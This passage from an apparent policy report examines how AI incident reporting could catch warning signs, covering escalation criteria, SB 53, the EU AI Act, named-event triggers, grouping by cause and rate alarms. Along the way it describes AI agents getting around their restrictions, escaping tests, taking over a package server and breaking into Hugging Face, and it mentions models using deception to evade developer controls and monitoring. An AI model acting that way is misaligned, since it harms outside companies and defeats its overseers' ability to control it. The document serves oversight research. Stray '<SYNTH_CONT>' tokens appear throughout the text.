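The criteria form a flowchart. Assessors check whether AI was a cause and whether existing rules exclude the subject, as they may for military uses. They escalate a few types of event immediately, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control. For everything else, they ask whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is reversible, and whether the incident was a near miss.

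| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | State-backed hackers' use of Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert: countries should share information or offer support | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
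| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; AI used in military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The deepfakes and the psychological harm looked alarming only when cases were grouped because, as in Rose's arithmetic, many small risks added up to a large one. At the peak, people used Grok to create about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but each image might rate only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, but no single conversation would have triggered escalation.

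These two results depended partly on judgement. A case had to reach level 4 to be escalated for severity, but Gomez and colleagues found that neither case did so in any single category of harm under the scale's numerical definitions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to add those up.

The exercise is a useful check for missed incidents but a poor test of false alarms. The same team designed the criteria, chose only ten incidents, and applied the criteria to them. To estimate false alarms, the team would have to run the criteria on a large sample of ordinary events, including ones nobody thought worth reporting.

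### Gaps in the law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
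- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody was hurt. Legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents with actual harm to address objections to the bill.

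The high thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk leave another gap. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below both thresholds. The law refers to a "single incident", so developers cannot add smaller incidents together to reach either one.

The European Union's AI Act has similar problems. Its categories of serious incident generally require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. That exception is hard to use as a tripwire because a developer would need to work out which legal obligations apply and which signs in its own data would show a breach.

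SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. OpenAI's agents took over the package server by 5 July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Even if the server takeover had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI could have reported it after the break-in and still met a 15-day deadline.

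A proposed federal law, the AI Kill Switch Act, has lower thresholds. According to MINT Research (2026), its triggers include interference with a lawful shutdown order and concealed behaviour that evades monitoring, even without confirmed harm. It would also cover unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the incident would have to occur outside structured testing, and lawyers could argue about whether an agent that escapes from a test and attacks a real company meets that condition. Exempting tests makes sense as a way to avoid punishing developers who look for bad behaviour, but not when the behaviour affects outsiders.

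### Events that always require a report

The World Health Organization requires countries to report every case of certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS, so officials do not have to decide whether a single case is serious enough to report. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for AI when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. For example, a company may know that its model helped someone with a biological weapon but cannot see what that person does next.

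This type of trigger is a good remedy for normalised warnings. At OpenAI, the on-call staff who investigated the 27 June alert could decide that the test did not need to stop. A rule that required an outside report whenever an agent gained control of company infrastructure would have taken part of the decision away from them. It would have applied by 5 July at the latest, when responders learned that agents had administrator control.

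Named events also make rules easier to enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that companies adopt measurable thresholds that outsiders can enforce and notify the authorities after crossing one. However, a list of named events cannot cover every failure, and a long list would bring back false alarms.

### Grouping incidents by cause

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial companies to count together computer failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues adapt this rule for AI by grouping incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical fault, model capability or context.

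A single case file for OpenAI's signals would have shown a growing problem. The message board in May, the scanning in June and the server takeover in July all involved agents getting around their restrictions through the same package server, but each seemed manageable on its own to the people who handled it.

Sometimes a pattern of failures is visible only across companies. Paté-Cornell describes how Ford's warranty covered its Explorer vehicles while Firestone's covered the tires, which split the records of tire failures between them. An insurer noticed the first signs in 1998, but Ford reacted only after about 500 injuries and 150 deaths. Congress then required manufacturers to report even minor problems to a federal agency. AI developers could similarly share reports of agents escaping from tests, since OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all had such incidents in 2026.

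Investigators can abuse grouping by defining a cause so broadly that almost any incident fits. To prevent this, an organisation has to define the causes and the time period before it looks at the incidents.

### Alarms for a change in rate

Some harms never stop, so an alarm that sounds whenever they occur would always be on. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and suggest setting a tolerance, as banks do for fraud losses, and responding when their rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally.

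Suppose a company normally receives 20 independent reports a month of agents exceeding their permissions. An alarm set at 34 reports would sound by chance about once in 31 years and could detect a rise of 70%. If the company normally receives only one report a month, an alarm about as strict would have to be set at five, so the rate would have to rise proportionally much more before the company noticed.

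One way to estimate the risk of a rare event is to count a more common precursor. In a 1990 study of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, Paté-Cornell and a colleague used the number of poorly bonded tiles found during maintenance to estimate that the tiles had about a one in 1,000 chance per flight of causing the loss of the shuttle. A NASA contractor later counted only tiles lost in flight. One had been lost in 68 flights, and the estimated risk fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles were lost, the estimate rose back to about one in 1,000. Similarly, an AI developer would learn more from counting all attempts to leave a test environment than from counting only the few that succeed.

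To interpret the count, a company also needs to know how many runs it covers and how consistently staff report incidents. Australian anaesthetists submitted anonymous reports of problems during operations, 80 of which involved a disconnected breathing circuit. Paté-Cornell's team assumed that anaesthetists had reported only a tenth of such cases, and estimated that disconnections happened in about 7 of every 10,000 operations. An AI company could make a similar correction by checking a random sample of runs for incidents its staff had failed to report.

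An alarm that compares each month only with the previous one can miss a slow rise. A rate that grows 3% a month doubles in two years, so the company should also compare the current rate with a fixed baseline. It should track serious incidents separately, since a steady total can hide a rise in them, as it did in one of OpenAI's training runs.

### Which feature helps with which mechanism

These features solve different problems, and the evidence for them varies.

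| Feature | Mechanism it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap standard response at amber | Middling readings are common, and extreme outcomes often follow them | Google has used one, but its effect is unknown |
| An alarm for several indicators together | Many small causes combine | Supported by the mathematics, but proposed only for AI loss of control |
| Compulsory reports of named events | People explain warnings away | In use for infectious diseases; tried on paper with ten AI incidents |
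| Grouping by cause | Each person sees only part of the problem | In use in finance; tried on paper with the same ten incidents |
| An alarm for a change in rate | Harm grows while each case looks minor | In use for bank fraud; proposed for AI |
| A random sample of uneventful runs | Accident records leave out exposure | Used in avalanche research; proposed for AI |
| A record of every response to an alarm | Prevented disasters disappear from the data | Medical simulations show that it helps only if the record is complete |
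| A limit on a model's permissions | Good behaviour encourages people to take more risk | No comparison of teams with and without limits |
| Monitoring of real use | The test measures the wrong thing, or the model recognises it | OpenAI says its monitors would have given an earlier warning in July |

Widespread use doesn't prove that a feature works. Health officials have had lists of notifiable diseases for decades, but we can't infer from that how many AI incidents a similar list would catch.

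Developers could test most of these features on their own records. For example, OpenAI could run each proposed trigger on the logs of all the agents in its July tests, including the majority that did not join the main message board, and count the early warnings and false alarms. The designers would already know about the Hugging Face incident, so they would then need to test the triggers on logs they had not seen.

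### Costs and abuse

Critics can reasonably object that acting on middling signals will delay many useful systems to prevent a few disasters. This trade-off arose in 2026, when the US government asked for limits on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later OpenAI's GPT-5.6, because of concerns about hacking, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports. *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June and that Anthropic made the model available worldwide again the next day. We can't tell whether the restrictions prevented any attacks, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

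Premature rules can also entrench ineffective policies, while delay can leave society exposed, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. It describes California's SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for better rules, and notes that the state still has to decide how to sort the incident reports it receives. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so California's choices may spread.

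The possibility of abuse is a stronger objection when officials act on vague or secret criteria. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to publish it. Secrecy may keep developers from training models to pass the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a restriction followed from a test result or from a wish to punish one company and help another.

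Leaving the decision to companies creates the opposite problem, because they pay for a pause but bear only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost 200 times as much as a pause, and the company would bear a tenth of that. At amber, with a 2% chance of disaster, a pause that removes the risk saves the company 0.4 times what the pause costs, but saves society as a whole four times what it costs. The company also has most of the relevant data and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, the least incentive to report it.

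The best answer to both objections is to make the automatic part of the response limited and easy to reverse. After a moderate signal, a developer could have to preserve its logs, tell an outside body and pause the affected run until someone has investigated. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is much more disruptive, so it should require stronger evidence, published criteria and an end date that officials can extend only if they justify doing so.
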